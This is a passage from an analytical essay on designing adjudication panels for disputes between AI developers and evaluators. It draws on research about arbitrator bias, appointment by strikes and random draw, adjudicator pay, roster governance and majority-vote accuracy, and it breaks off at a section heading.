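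The participants also answered alone, whereas a real tribunal deliberates. The post on Wolters Kluwer acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how individual bias affects a group's decision. The other members might talk a nominee out of a biased view, or they might give in to avoid conflict.

All of this evidence comes from one set of experiments, which Puig and Strezhnev also used for a companion paper, *The David Effect* (2017), on whether a difference in wealth between the parties influences arbitrators. The data and code are public as *Replication Data for* "Affiliation Bias in Arbitration" (2017), so critics can check the analysis.

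### What real votes show

In *Empirical Essays on the Institutional Design of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, Rao (2019) looked for bias in 500 ICSID cases registered before 2016. The data cover 449 arbitrators and 821 votes. Rao examined whether arbitrators vote in ways that build a reputation that attracts future appointments, and whether they favour the kind of party that has appointed them most often.

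For the question about reputation, Rao used an equation of this form:

*Vote* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *Reputation* + *controls* + *arbitrator effect* + *error*

*Vote* is 1 if the arbitrator voted for the investor and 0 otherwise. *Reputation* is the share of the arbitrator's earlier votes that went to investors, minus the average share for all arbitrators at the time. The controls include the economic sector and the type of government action in dispute. The arbitrator effect is a separate constant for each person, which accounts for any fixed leaning. If arbitrators were building a reputation for favouring investors, *β*₁ should be positive, because a pro-investor record would predict more pro-investor votes. The estimate was −0.386, so a more pro-investor record predicted fewer pro-investor votes.

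But simple arithmetic could produce that result. If an arbitrator casts two votes for each side and the first two go to investors, the last two must go to states. The equation compares each arbitrator with their own average, so *β*₁ tends to be negative even when nobody is thinking about reputation.

To allow for this, Rao shuffled the order of each arbitrator's votes 1,000 times and reran the equation on each shuffled set. These sets also produced negative values. The real value fell at the 92nd percentile of the shuffled values, which was not unusual enough to rule out chance. Rao concluded that there was no evidence that arbitrators voted to shape their reputations.

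Rao published a later version of the study in 2021. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, cite it as finding that arbitrators tend to vote against their earlier reputations, perhaps to look neutral. In the 2019 version's shuffling test, most of this pattern appears even when the order of the votes is random, which is a reason to be careful about taking the finding as reassurance that arbitrators correct for a one-sided record.

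Rao also found no sign that arbitrators favour whichever side has appointed them most often, but the result is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loyalty effect. The estimate for investors is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.196 and a 95% interval from about −0.42 to 0.35. An arbitrator whose appointments had all come from investors could therefore be up to 35 percentage points more likely to vote for an investor than one never appointed by an investor, or up to 42 points less likely.

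Neither result contradicts the experiment, because Puig and Strezhnev tested whether knowing who appointed you in a case affects your judgement in that case, while Rao asked about past votes and past appointments. Rao's data also record votes coarsely. Any award above zero counts as a vote for the investor, so a state's nominee who persuaded colleagues to cut the damages from $100 million to $10 million would still appear to have voted against the state. All three tribunal members count as supporting the award unless one of them published a disagreement, and Peinhardt and Miller found that 86% of cases were unanimous. The nominees in those cases may have been fair-minded, or they may have bargained in private.

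Kapeliuk's *The Repeat Appointment Factor* challenges the belief that often-appointed arbitrators are biased towards investors. That is a separate issue from bias towards the appointing party, because a system can be balanced between investors and states overall while each nominee leans towards the side that appointed them.

Rao found that states were more likely to appoint arbitrators with a record of voting for states, and found weaker evidence that investors preferred arbitrators with a record of voting for investors. When the two parties had to agree on an arbitrator, they tended to choose one with a more balanced record. Only about 20% of arbitrators showed no fixed leaning towards either side, but many had cast only a few votes, so some of the apparent leanings are probably due to chance.

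Rao took these results as an argument against replacing arbitrators with a permanent court, because judges drawn from the same pool of people would have the same leanings. That is true of the pool as a whole, but a neutral appointing authority (an outside person or institution that names the adjudicators) would not search the pool for the person most likely to help one side.

### How parties choose their nominees

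Tobias Traxler interviewed 48 people who work in investment arbitration about how this search is done. In The Practice, he reports that a party's lawyers first work out which issues will decide the case. They draw up a shortlist from intuition and their firm's records, then study each candidate with research tools and public data. They also try to predict how much influence the candidate will have over the other two members. They look for hard work, legal ability and good social skills, and avoid people who have taken entrenched public positions, because the other members may not listen to them.

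Brower and Rosenberg are therefore partly right. Good lawyers do avoid obvious partisans, but they do so because a sympathetic person whom the others respect is more useful, so nominees need not be neutral. Brower and Rosenberg come close to accepting this when they explain why nearly all published dissents favour the side that appointed the dissenter. They fairly describe the selection effect when they attribute the pattern to a "shared outlook" between nominee and party, the product of "good due diligence by counsel".

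Investors seem to be better than states at choosing arbitrators. *Pro-Claimant bias in arbitrator selection* (Traxler, 2024) found that states often cannot hire lawyers and find a suitable arbitrator before the deadline. Some states choose a famous jurist with little experience of these cases, or a famous arbitrator who is known to favour investors. Others choose someone with entrenched public views, or leave the choice to an appointing authority. The pro-claimant bias therefore lies in how well each side chooses, and it could exist even if every arbitrator decided honestly.

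Interviews cannot show how much this affects results, and lawyers may overrate a skill that they charge for. The Practice summarises other studies, which found that tribunals made up mostly of people whom investors usually appoint were more likely to accept jurisdiction and to hold the state liable, and typically awarded more than average. The reverse was true when most members were people whom states usually appoint. These studies have the weakness already described, because the strength of a case may affect who ends up on the tribunal.

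Unequal skill in choosing nominees gives one side an advantage. Suppose three members vote independently on a question so close that a neutral member is equally likely to vote either way, and that a well-chosen nominee votes for the appointing side 70% of the time. If both sides choose well, each still wins half the time. If one side chooses badly and gets a neutral member, the other side wins 60% of the time. The affiliation effect may largely cancel out because it should pull both nominees about equally, but the selection effect cancels out only if both sides are equally good at choosing.

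Even when the nominees' slants cancel out, they give the chair more influence over the outcome. With two well-chosen nominees in this example, the chair casts the deciding vote 58% of the time, compared with 50% on a neutral panel. The more predictable the nominees are, the closer the chair comes to deciding alone.

### Which objections the experiment survives

Critics usually object that studies of arbitrator bias cannot separate bias from the strength of the cases or the parties' choice of arbitrator. The design of Puig and Strezhnev's experiment avoids this problem. Rogers's argument that some bias is inevitable doesn't undermine the result either. The participants with blind appointments presumably had all the ordinary human biases too, and the 20-point gap is in addition to those.

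The experiment does not bear on her argument that party-appointed arbitrators serve a purpose, because it did not test what nominees contribute to a group. A nominee may lean towards one side and still stop the other members from making a mistake. But the comparison with a devil's advocate has a weakness. In the original version of that idea, members take turns at the role and challenge whatever the others agree on, whereas a party's nominee has a reason to object only when the group is moving against that party. If all three members share a mistaken assumption that suits both sides, neither nominee has much reason to question it.

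The experiment does not refute Brower and Rosenberg's argument about trust either, because a system can be slightly slanted and still be the only one that both sides will accept. Giorgetti, in *Who Decides Who Decides in International Investment Arbitration?*, would keep party appointment and address bias by making arbitrators easier to remove and widening the pool. But removal is a poor remedy for either kind of slant. An arbitrator who honestly holds views that suit one side has broken no rule, and the affiliation effect can influence arbitrators without their knowledge.

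### What nominees would probably do on an AI panel

The people in these studies were mostly lawyers dealing with treaties, damages and costs, so applying the results to capability disputes is an extrapolation. The selection effect seems the safest result to apply, because it requires only that candidates hold different views and that the parties can find out what they are. AI researchers disagree about how to test models, and many publish their opinions.

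A developer would probably nominate someone who gives weight to tests that find no danger and wants to see a working attack before calling a model dangerous. An evaluator would nominate someone who thinks such results usually reflect weak elicitation. Both are respectable scientific positions, but either can go too far. The developer's nominee might clear every model that had not yet done harm, and the evaluator's nominee might never accept that a model was safe, because better elicitation is always possible in principle.

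The affiliation effect would matter most where a panel has to use its judgement. In the disputes described earlier, the panel would have to judge questions such as whether a browser and an operating system are enough to count as "many" critical systems, and how sure Anthropic should have been that its speed-up was below two. The effect should matter much less in deciding whether a survey respondent answered a question. We can only guess how large it would be. Scientists may be more used than arbitrators to changing their minds in response to data, but they have less practice at ignoring who appointed them.

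Rao's results on reappointment are not very reassuring here, because ICSID arbitrators get work from many investors and states, and no single one is likely to control much of an arbitrator's future income. There are only a few frontier developers, so a developer's nominee might reasonably expect the next appointment, research grant or job to come from the same company. A private evaluator that often brings disputes could have similar influence over its nominees, though it would usually have less money to offer.

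It is less clear which side would choose better. Developers can afford experienced lawyers and could keep records on every candidate. Evaluators know the testing community well and may be better at judging candidates' technical views. A government evaluator could have the same trouble as Traxler's states, especially if it had days instead of months to find an adjudicator. A small evaluator with one dispute a year would learn more slowly than a developer facing several evaluators at once.

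Party appointment would also do little for people outside the dispute. If the developer and the evaluator each nominated one panelist and agreed on a chair, all three might come from the same small professional community. Two nominees who disagreed about elicitation could still agree that the evidence should stay secret, or that some level of danger is normal in the industry. Rogers values representativeness, but these nominees would represent only the two parties.

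### What a developer gives up without a nominee

A developer that could not appoint anyone would lose some protections, including having a person in the room when the panel deliberates. The developer's experts can explain at the hearing why a test was unrealistic, but they cannot correct a misunderstanding that comes up after they have left. For example, the panel could confuse a model's scores with and without safeguards and reach the wrong decision without anyone noticing. The developer could regain some of this protection if the panel let both sides correct the factual part of its draft ruling, as Brundage and colleagues propose for draft audits.

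Without party appointment, the developer would also lose its protection against a biased appointing authority. Brower and Rosenberg's worry about politics applies with some force to AI. If a government made the appointments, the developer might face that government's evaluator before a panel the government had picked. If a safety organisation kept the list of candidates, developers would suspect that it was full of former evaluators. Evaluators would have the opposite worry about a list kept by the developers' Frontier Model Forum. An appointing authority is better than party appointment only if it is neutral, and neither side should have to take its neutrality on trust.

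Appointing one of the three panel members also gives a developer some say over who sees its secrets, which might make it more willing to hand over details of its training methods. But this protection is limited, because the developer would still have to show those details to the other two members.

An evaluator would give up the same things and might miss them more. A small organisation challenging a large company has reason to fear that a neutral-looking panel will defer to the people who built the model.

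For a panel with legal authority over developers, these losses do not seem large enough to justify party appointment. The selection effect is well supported, the affiliation effect has one good experiment behind it, and most of what a nominee contributes can be supplied in other ways. A voluntary panel is a harder case because a developer can refuse to take part, and Brower and Rosenberg may be right that the power to appoint persuades parties to accept a ruling. If developers would not join on any other terms, a panel with two nominees and a strong, independent chair would be better than no panel. The chair would then probably decide most of the close cases, so the designers should take the most care over that appointment.

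## Choosing how adjudicators are appointed and paid

If developers will join a panel only if they can nominate a member, the panel can still hide from each nominee which side chose them. A panel with legal authority has more options. An appointing authority could pick the members, a computer could draw them at random, or each side could strike names from a list and rank the rest. All of these methods can go wrong, and how the panel pays its members affects how badly.

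### Hiding who made the appointment

Under blind appointment, each side sends a name to a neutral registrar. The registrar checks both nominees for conflicts of interest, invites them without saying who proposed them, and pays them from a joint account so that the invoices don't reveal who nominated them. The parties may not contact the nominees. Puig argues in *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) that this is a promising way to reduce bias because the parties still take part in forming the tribunal. Puig also expects limits to how much bias it can correct and practical problems in running it.

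Blinding can only reduce the affiliation effect, because a developer can still look for someone who distrusts findings of danger.

A nominee may also guess which side appointed them. A researcher who has argued in print that most capability tests are too weak would expect an evaluator to want them on the panel, and would have a further clue if one side's written arguments kept citing their papers. As a rough illustration, suppose a nominee's slant depends on how confident they are about who appointed them. At 50% confidence, the pulls towards the two sides cancel out. At 80%, a pull of 0.8 towards one side and 0.2 towards the other leaves 60% of the slant they would have if they were certain.

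The registrar could check whether appointments stay secret by asking nominees, after each ruling, who they think appointed them. Researchers sometimes ask patients in drug trials a similar question. If 15 or more of the first 20 nominees guessed correctly, they would probably be finding out who appointed them, since chance alone would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

Either party could also deliberately defeat the secrecy by passing a message through a mutual acquaintance or choosing someone whose opinions everyone knows. And since a blind nominee feels no particular loyalty, a party might look for someone more committed to its views, which would make the selection effect worse. Blind appointment improves on open party appointment, but it mainly suits a voluntary panel that cannot get developers to take part in any other way.

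### Leaving the choice to an authority or to chance

An appointing authority picks the members, usually from its own roster, and the parties can object only for a good reason. Neither party can then search for a sympathetic member, and no member owes the job to a party. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, cite appointment rules of this kind at the International Chamber of Commerce and the London Court of International Arbitration.

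But the authority can reintroduce both kinds of slant. Its staff may have their own views about AI risk, and members may try to please whoever can reappoint them. The danger is greatest if one side controls the choice of authority. As Klement and Neeman point out, a provider chosen by one side may drop from its roster anyone who seems biased against that side. The people who remain are either fair or slanted towards that side, so even a random draw from the roster would favour it.

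If the roster is sound, drawing adjudicators at random removes the authority's discretion over individual cases. When Klement and Neeman wrote, New York selected arbitrators at random in its court-run arbitration programme, while California let the parties veto candidates. For an AI panel, the registrar would publish the roster in advance, remove anyone with a conflict, number the remaining names, and pick using a random number that nobody could have predicted. The draw takes minutes, which is useful when a developer may launch a model within a week of its tests.

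When members are drawn from a roster, neither side can choose sympathetic ones, and members have no appointing party to favour. The remaining ways to game the method involve the roster. A developer could offer consulting work to the members it fears most, so that they would have to step aside from its cases. In a field this small, a few contracts could noticeably change who is likely to be drawn. Members would need to agree to refuse such work while on the roster, and the panel would probably have to pay them for that.

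Chance can also produce a lopsided panel. Suppose a large roster is one-third inclined towards developers, one-third towards evaluators and one-third neutral. A random panel of three would have a majority inclined towards developers 26% of the time, and towards evaluators equally often. This evens out over many cases, but that does little to help a developer with one important model. The registrar could instead draw one person from each third, but someone would then have to sort the candidates by opinion, and could slant the panel by putting people in the wrong group.

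### Striking and ranking names

Appointing adjudicators from a list gives both sides some control without letting either choose alone. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, uses lists in disputes between firms and their customers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) describes the procedure. For a tribunal of three, a computer draws three random lists of ten people, one for each seat. Each side can strike names from each list, up to a limit set at four in 2007, and ranks the rest, giving 1 to its favourite. FINRA adds the two sides' ranks, and the person with the lowest total gets the seat.

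Suppose an AI panel uses a similar system to fill one seat, with seven candidates and two strikes for each side. The developer's order of preference is A, B, C, D, E, F, G. The evaluator's is E, C, D, F, B, A, G. Both put G last because G knows little about testing models.

If both sides are honest, each strikes its bottom two names and ranks the other five in its true order. C then wins with a total of 5, as the developer's third choice and the evaluator's second.

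But the evaluator would prefer E. It can expect the developer to strike F and G, so it can strike C, the compromise candidate, instead of G. It can then rank F and G above B and D. If the developer stays honest, E wins. The developer can get B the same way, by striking C and E, moving B to the top of its ranking and putting G above D and F. The table shows what happens if both sides do this.

| Candidate | Developer, honest | Evaluator, honest | Total | Developer, tactical | Evaluator, tactical | Total |
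|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | struck | out | 2 | struck | out |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | struck | struck | out |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 6 | struck | 1 | out |
| F | struck | 4 | out | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| G | struck | struck | out | 3 | 3 | 6 |

B and G tie on 6. If the registrar breaks the tie by lot, G has a 50% chance of getting the seat, despite being the one person neither side wanted. Each side had relied on the other to strike G.

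De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied this problem in theory and in a laboratory. Their version gives each side more strikes. From a list of *n* names, where *n* is odd, each side strikes (*n* − 1)/2, or three out of seven. They wanted a procedure that never selects someone when both sides prefer another candidate, and never gives either side someone from the lower half of its own ranking. The list meets both conditions if the parties use it honestly. But de Clippel and colleagues proved that when the parties act strategically and know each other's preferences, no procedure in which they choose at the same time can guarantee both conditions.

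They proposed a two-turn procedure called shortlisting. One side picks (*n* + 1)/2 of the *n* names, and the other chooses the arbitrator from those. In the example, the developer would shortlist four people. Its best move is to list C, its favorite among the evaluator's top four, along with the evaluator's bottom three. The evaluator then picks C. C also wins if the evaluator goes first. In other examples the order can change the winner, so a coin toss should decide who starts.

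In the experiment, 158 students chose repeatedly from five options, each worth between nothing and $1 to them. Strikes and ranks was used by 70 students and shortlisting by 88. The researchers tried four pairs of preferences. With strikes and ranks, only 26% to 50% of choices were honest, depending on the pair. The share of results that failed at least one condition ranged from 9% to 27% under strikes and ranks, compared with 3% to 18% under shortlisting. Shortlisting did better for all four pairs, though for one the difference was small enough to be chance.

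That exception shows a weakness of shortlisting. Both players had the same second choice, so a compromise was available. Some first movers left it off the shortlist and offered their own favourite alongside options that the other player disliked. Some second movers then picked an option that was worse for both, apparently to punish the first mover. A developer and an evaluator already in a bitter dispute might do the same.

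Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to what lawyers would do, but there is a hint of tactical ranking in real cases too. In public-sector labour disputes in New Jersey, De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators twice, with neither selected in between. In about a third of these, the employer reversed the order. Some employers may have changed their minds or had a different kind of case.

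### Vetoes and published records

Strikes are also meant to remove biased people. If each side strikes the candidates who lean furthest against it, those near the middle should remain. Klement and Neeman tested this reasoning with a mathematical model in which some arbitrators always rule for the same side. The others know the right answer and prefer to give it, but they also want to be hired again. The parties in the model have only a rough idea of who is biased.

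Vetoes produce more correct rulings than a random draw when some arbitrators may favour one side and some the other, but they can do harm when all the bias runs in one direction. Suppose 70% of the people on a roster always favour developers, the rest are fair, and both sides know who is who. A random draw picks a fair person 30% of the time. If the registrar instead draws three names and gives each side one veto, the developer strikes a fair person if there is one, and the evaluator strikes a biased one. A fair person remains only if at least two of the three were fair, which happens 22% of the time. If 70% of the roster were fair instead, vetoes would raise the chance of a fair adjudicator from 70% to 78%, so they work best on a roster that is already mostly fair.

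In the model, publishing each adjudicator's record of wins and losses can backfire, even though it seems an obvious way to help the parties use their vetoes well. If evaluators suspect a panel member of favouring developers, an honest ruling in a case where the developer is plainly right would strengthen that suspicion. The member therefore has a reason to rule wrongly for the evaluator, because doing so would remove it.

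Klement and Neeman count a correct ruling as worth 1 to the arbitrator and each appointment as worth a fee of *b*. An arbitrator who gets a second and last case will decide it correctly, so that case is worth 1 + *b*. Ruling wrongly in the first case pays if

(*increase in the chance of a second appointment*) × (1 + *b*) > 1.

If the fee is worth as much to the arbitrator as a correct ruling (*b* = 1), the arbitrator benefits from a wrong ruling only if it raises the chance of another appointment by more than 50 percentage points. If the fee is worth nine times as much, a gain of just over 10 points is enough. Published records therefore improve accuracy when fees are low but can reduce it when fees are high. A member with an even balance of wins and losses may be fair or may have made some wrong rulings to look fair.

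Klement and Neeman say that records of past rulings would be clearly useful if they showed whether the rulings were correct. Records could sometimes show this in AI disputes, because a model that a panel cleared might later do what the panel said it could not. It is harder to detect when a panel wrongly rules that a model is dangerous, because the developer then adds safeguards and the model causes no harm, just as if the ruling had been correct. Members judged on their visible mistakes would therefore learn to rule that a model is dangerous whenever they were unsure, and developers could fairly object. Publishing the reasons for each ruling would be better than publishing a tally, since other experts could then judge the reasoning whichever way the case went.

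### When one side knows the candidates better

De Clippel and colleagues assume that both sides know the candidates equally well, which is not true in brokerage disputes. Egan and colleagues studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019 and found large differences between arbitrators after allowing for the type of case. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

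For 536 cases, the data include the whole random list of arbitrators as well as the people selected. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. This suggests that firms are better than customers at striking names, since leaning towards the industry would not help an arbitrator get chosen if both sides were equally good at it. The comparison is between people on the same list, so the strength of the customer's claim cannot easily explain the difference. The firms' advantage also shrank by more than half after FINRA limited the number of strikes in 2007.

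Firms face these cases repeatedly, and many reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers have only one case. FINRA sends customers a report on each candidate's work history and past cases. A determined customer could in principle use these reports to calculate which arbitrators were generous, but few would. Customers who hired a specialist lawyer got arbitrators whose awards were typically about eight points higher than those of the arbitrators chosen when customers represented themselves.

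Egan and colleagues then built a model to estimate what would happen if neither side had any say in the selection. The average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the sum claimed, or by about $60,000 a case. About 60% of this gap comes from firms' skill at striking names. The other 40% arises because arbitrators are paid only when chosen, so they tilt their rulings towards the better-informed side. A single well-informed customer cannot escape this second effect, because arbitrators across the pool have already tilted their rulings towards firms. The model treats arbitrators' own views of a fair award as the standard, and those views could also be wrong.

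In this model, several reforms that sound helpful to customers would reduce their awards. Raising the number of strikes from four to six on a list of ten would cut the average award by six points, as would doubling arbitrators' fees. Lengthening the list to 15 while keeping four strikes would raise the average award by 3.7 points. FINRA's 2017 change gave the parties a longer list of public arbitrators and more strikes, and Egan and colleagues estimate a net loss to customers of 0.7 points.

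Whether developers would have the same advantage depends on whom they face. AISI and METR would probably return to the panel often, so a dispute between OpenAI and AISI would look more like one between an employer and a union. But a university laboratory or a watchdog group such as the Midas Project might bring only one claim in several years, which would put it in much the same position as a brokerage customer. A small new developer facing AISI for the first time would itself be at a disadvantage.

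The effect probably would not be the same size in AI disputes. Brokerage arbitrators have wide discretion over how much money to award, whereas a panel deciding whether a model got through a network has much less. Competition among members for work could still have an effect, because there are so few frontier developers that members could easily learn what each one liked.

A designer should write the rules with the least experienced party in mind. A random draw in which neither side can strike names protects that party best. If the parties insist on some control, the panel could offer a long list and allow very few strikes. A well-informed side with one strike out of ten names can remove only the person it fears most, but with four it can remove almost everyone who leans the other way.

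### Who pays the members

The best evidence on pay comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up their readings.

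*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants, run with the regulator. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

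Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did when measured again. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Emissions from plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

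False reports did not disappear. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the measures depend on one another. For example, auditors who were paid more but not checked could still take bribes, and checks would do little if a plant could still choose the most lenient auditor.

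The lesson for an AI panel is an inference, since panel members weigh arguments, while these auditors measured smoke and waste water. But the experiment helps explain an apparent conflict over fees. Higher pay went along with more honest work in Gujarat, but made arbitrators more biased in the brokerage model. Gujarat plants could no longer choose their auditors, so auditors did not get more work by pleasing them. Good pay is therefore safer when the parties being judged have no say in who judges them.

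Panel members should get the same fee whoever wins, and part of their pay should be a retainer for being on the roster, so they depend less on being chosen for cases. Egan and colleagues suggest something similar for brokerage arbitrators. A retainer of $20,000 for each of 30 members would cost $600,000 a year, less than a tenth of what an investor spends on average in a single investment case.

A bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy for AI panels. The colleges could check a reading by taking another from the same chimney a few days later. If a second AI panel reheard a sample of cases and the original members earned more for agreeing with it, those members would have a reason to guess the popular answer. Repeating a disputed test on the model would be a fairer check, but it would cover only the factual part of a ruling.

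The experiment does not show who should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A levy on frontier developers would make the companies that create the risk pay for adjudicating disputes about it. If each company owed the levy every year, whether or not it had a dispute, no payment would depend on a ruling. But there are few such companies, and one might supply a quarter of the budget. Under a voluntary scheme, it could threaten to leave after losing a case. To address this, developers could pay several years' contributions in advance into a fund they could not withdraw from.

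Filing fees would discourage weak claims, but they would also keep out small evaluators with strong ones. If the panel depended on fees, it would have an incentive to attract more cases and to please whoever filed most often. A modest fee, refunded unless the panel found the claim frivolous, would avoid most of these problems.

Public money would keep the panel from depending financially on either side when a private evaluator brings the case. It works less well when the evaluator is AISI or the dispute is with a regulator, because the government would then be funding the judges of its own case. A legislature could also cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. The most robust arrangement is probably a levy whose rate the law fixes for several years, with a small refundable filing fee and public money to cover any shortfall.

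### Who could keep the roster

Every appointment method except party appointment, whether open or blind, depends on a trustworthy roster of adjudicators. AISI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum are each too close to one side to maintain the roster alone. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more neutral, but it would have accredited many of the evaluators whose findings the panel would judge.

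An established arbitration institution could run the draw and handle the money. It has the administrative experience and no stake in AI testing, but it would not know which candidates understand elicitation, so a separate admissions committee could judge that. Scientific academies might name most of the committee's members, with developers and evaluators naming equal numbers of the rest. The academies would have to choose some members from outside the small circle of people who work on frontier AI. Gujarat is a useful precedent because the colleges that repeated the measurements were licensed for a different class of plant and could never compete for the audits they were checking.

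Industry could capture the roster through the roster's entry requirements. If members had to have worked on frontier models, nearly everyone on the list would be a current or former employee of a developer. About 40% of the brokerage arbitrators had worked in the securities industry. Their experiences there seem to have influenced their decisions, since those whom customers had complained about gave lower awards and those whom the industry had fired gave higher ones. In 2015 FINRA stopped counting anyone who had ever worked in finance as a "public" arbitrator. So strict a rule would be impractical for an AI panel, but the panel could limit the shares of former developer staff and former evaluator staff on its roster.

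A government could do the same through security clearances, which members may need in order to see secret evidence. The US government could then decide who judges an order like the one it gave Anthropic. It should have to grant or refuse clearance when a person joins the roster, before anyone knows which disputes that person will hear.

The roster's keeper could also remove people quietly once it saw how they ruled. Fixed terms would make that difficult. The keeper should publish the names of everyone it admits or removes, with reasons, and the number of applicants it turns down from each background. A developer or evaluator who suspected the roster was coming to favour the other side could then check.

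## Setting the panel's size, expertise and chair

A designer with a sound roster and a fair way of drawing panels from it still has to decide how many members each panel should have, what they should know and who should chair it. These choices affect how often a panel reaches the right answer, partly through simple arithmetic.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose a panel's chair correctly answers a factual question, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, 80% of the time. If the other two members are nominees who always back opposite sides, their votes cancel out and the chair decides the answer. The panel is then right 80% of the time, the same as the chair alone.

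Three neutral members who judge independently do better. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number of members *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

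where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members are right. Five members give 94.2% and seven give 96.7%.

The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. It also works in reverse, so if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time, and on a panel of five 31.7%. Members could be wrong this often in an AI dispute if the usual tests made a model look weaker than it was and most experts trusted those tests. Adding more of those experts would make the wrong answer more likely.

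Two partisan members appointed by the parties could ensure that the chair hears the best case for each side. If that raised the chair's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the panel would match three neutral members. The improvement would probably be smaller, because the parties' own lawyers and experts already argue both sides at the hearing.

Two opposed nominees also do nothing to reduce the effect of a chair's bias. On close questions, a chair who sides with developers 60% of the time would give them 60% of the rulings. If the other two members were instead equally likely to vote either way, developers would win 55% of the rulings with the same chair.

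The panel's voting rule matters as well as its size. With three independent members who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would clear 10.4% of dangerous models. Requiring a unanimous vote to clear a model would reduce that to 0.8%, but the panel would then clear only 51.2% of safe models. Developers could fairly object that this amounts to a ban, so a majority is the better default.

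### When members make the same mistakes

The gain from extra votes depends on members making different mistakes. People who trained in the same laboratory, worked for the same company or learned the same test methods may make the same ones. A simple model shows how much this reduces the gain. In some share of disputes, all the members rely on the same method and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. In the rest, they judge independently.

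| Members | Always independent | Same answer in a quarter of disputes | Same answer in half of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 92.5% | 88.3% |

Three independent members are more reliable than seven who share an answer in half of disputes. In the last column, the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many members it has.

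Replacing one of three like-minded members with an equally accurate outsider doesn't make the panel's vote more accurate. When the other two share a mistake, they outvote the newcomer, so the panel's accuracy stays at 84.8%. Replacing two members with people from two different backgrounds raises it to 89.6%. The panel would still improve if the newcomers were somewhat less accurate than the specialists they replaced. If each newcomer were right 75% of the time, the panel would be right 86% of the time. It would be worse than the original only if the newcomers' accuracy fell below about 73%.

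No single background should have a majority of the seats. A panel of three might include one person who has tested models for a developer, one who has worked for an evaluator, and one from another field, such as statistics or security engineering. Sorting candidates by employment is easier than sorting them by opinion, because a registrar can check a work history. Members should also write down their first view of each factual question before they discuss it, so that each forms a judgement before a confident colleague can sway them.

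### Who sits on investment tribunals

Investment arbitrators come from a narrow group. In *Social Capital in the Arbitration Market*, Puig mapped 1,463 ICSID appointments from 1972 to 2014, linking arbitrators who had sat together, and found a small, tightly connected core. Puig also interviewed 12 arbitrators and 25 other practitioners. Early appointees kept an advantage, because each appointment made the next one more likely. Puig suggests that cautious lawyers, who cannot study every candidate, may fall back on familiar names.

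Of the 419 arbitrators in Puig's data, 56% had sat with three or fewer colleagues, while 33 people had sat with at least 20 (Pauwelyn, 2015, *The Rule of Law Without the Rule of Lawyers?*). Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro (2018) later found, in *Does an Arbitrator's Background Influence the Outcome of an Investor-State Arbitration?*, that 25 of 541 arbitrators held 35% of all appointments and 267 had been appointed only once. About 87% of the arbitrators had experience of other international arbitration, and about 70% had worked in private practice.

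People with such similar careers may well share blind spots, but these figures measure appointments, not errors. Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro generally found no decisive effect of background on results. They relied largely on dissents, which appeared in 102 of 528 concluded cases. Dissents are a poor way to detect shared mistakes, because three arbitrators with the same blind spot would agree.

Waibel and Wu (2017), as summarised by Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro, did find that tribunals' decisions were strongly related to the arbitrators' policy preferences. The decisions were only weakly related to an outside measure of each case's legal strength. This comparison at least tries to account for the strength of the cases, but it depends on the outside measure being accurate.

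It is hard to predict from a panellist's former job which side they will favour. Strezhnev (2016) found that investors won more often when the tribunal's president came from a rich country and had worked in government than when the president had worked only in private practice or academia. By contrast, Pauwelyn reports that Voeten found former diplomats at the European Court of Human Rights tended to support governments. A designer of AI panels shouldn't assume that a former AISI tester will favour evaluators or that a former OpenAI employee will favour developers, since someone who left a company unhappily might lean the other way.

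### How much depends on the chair

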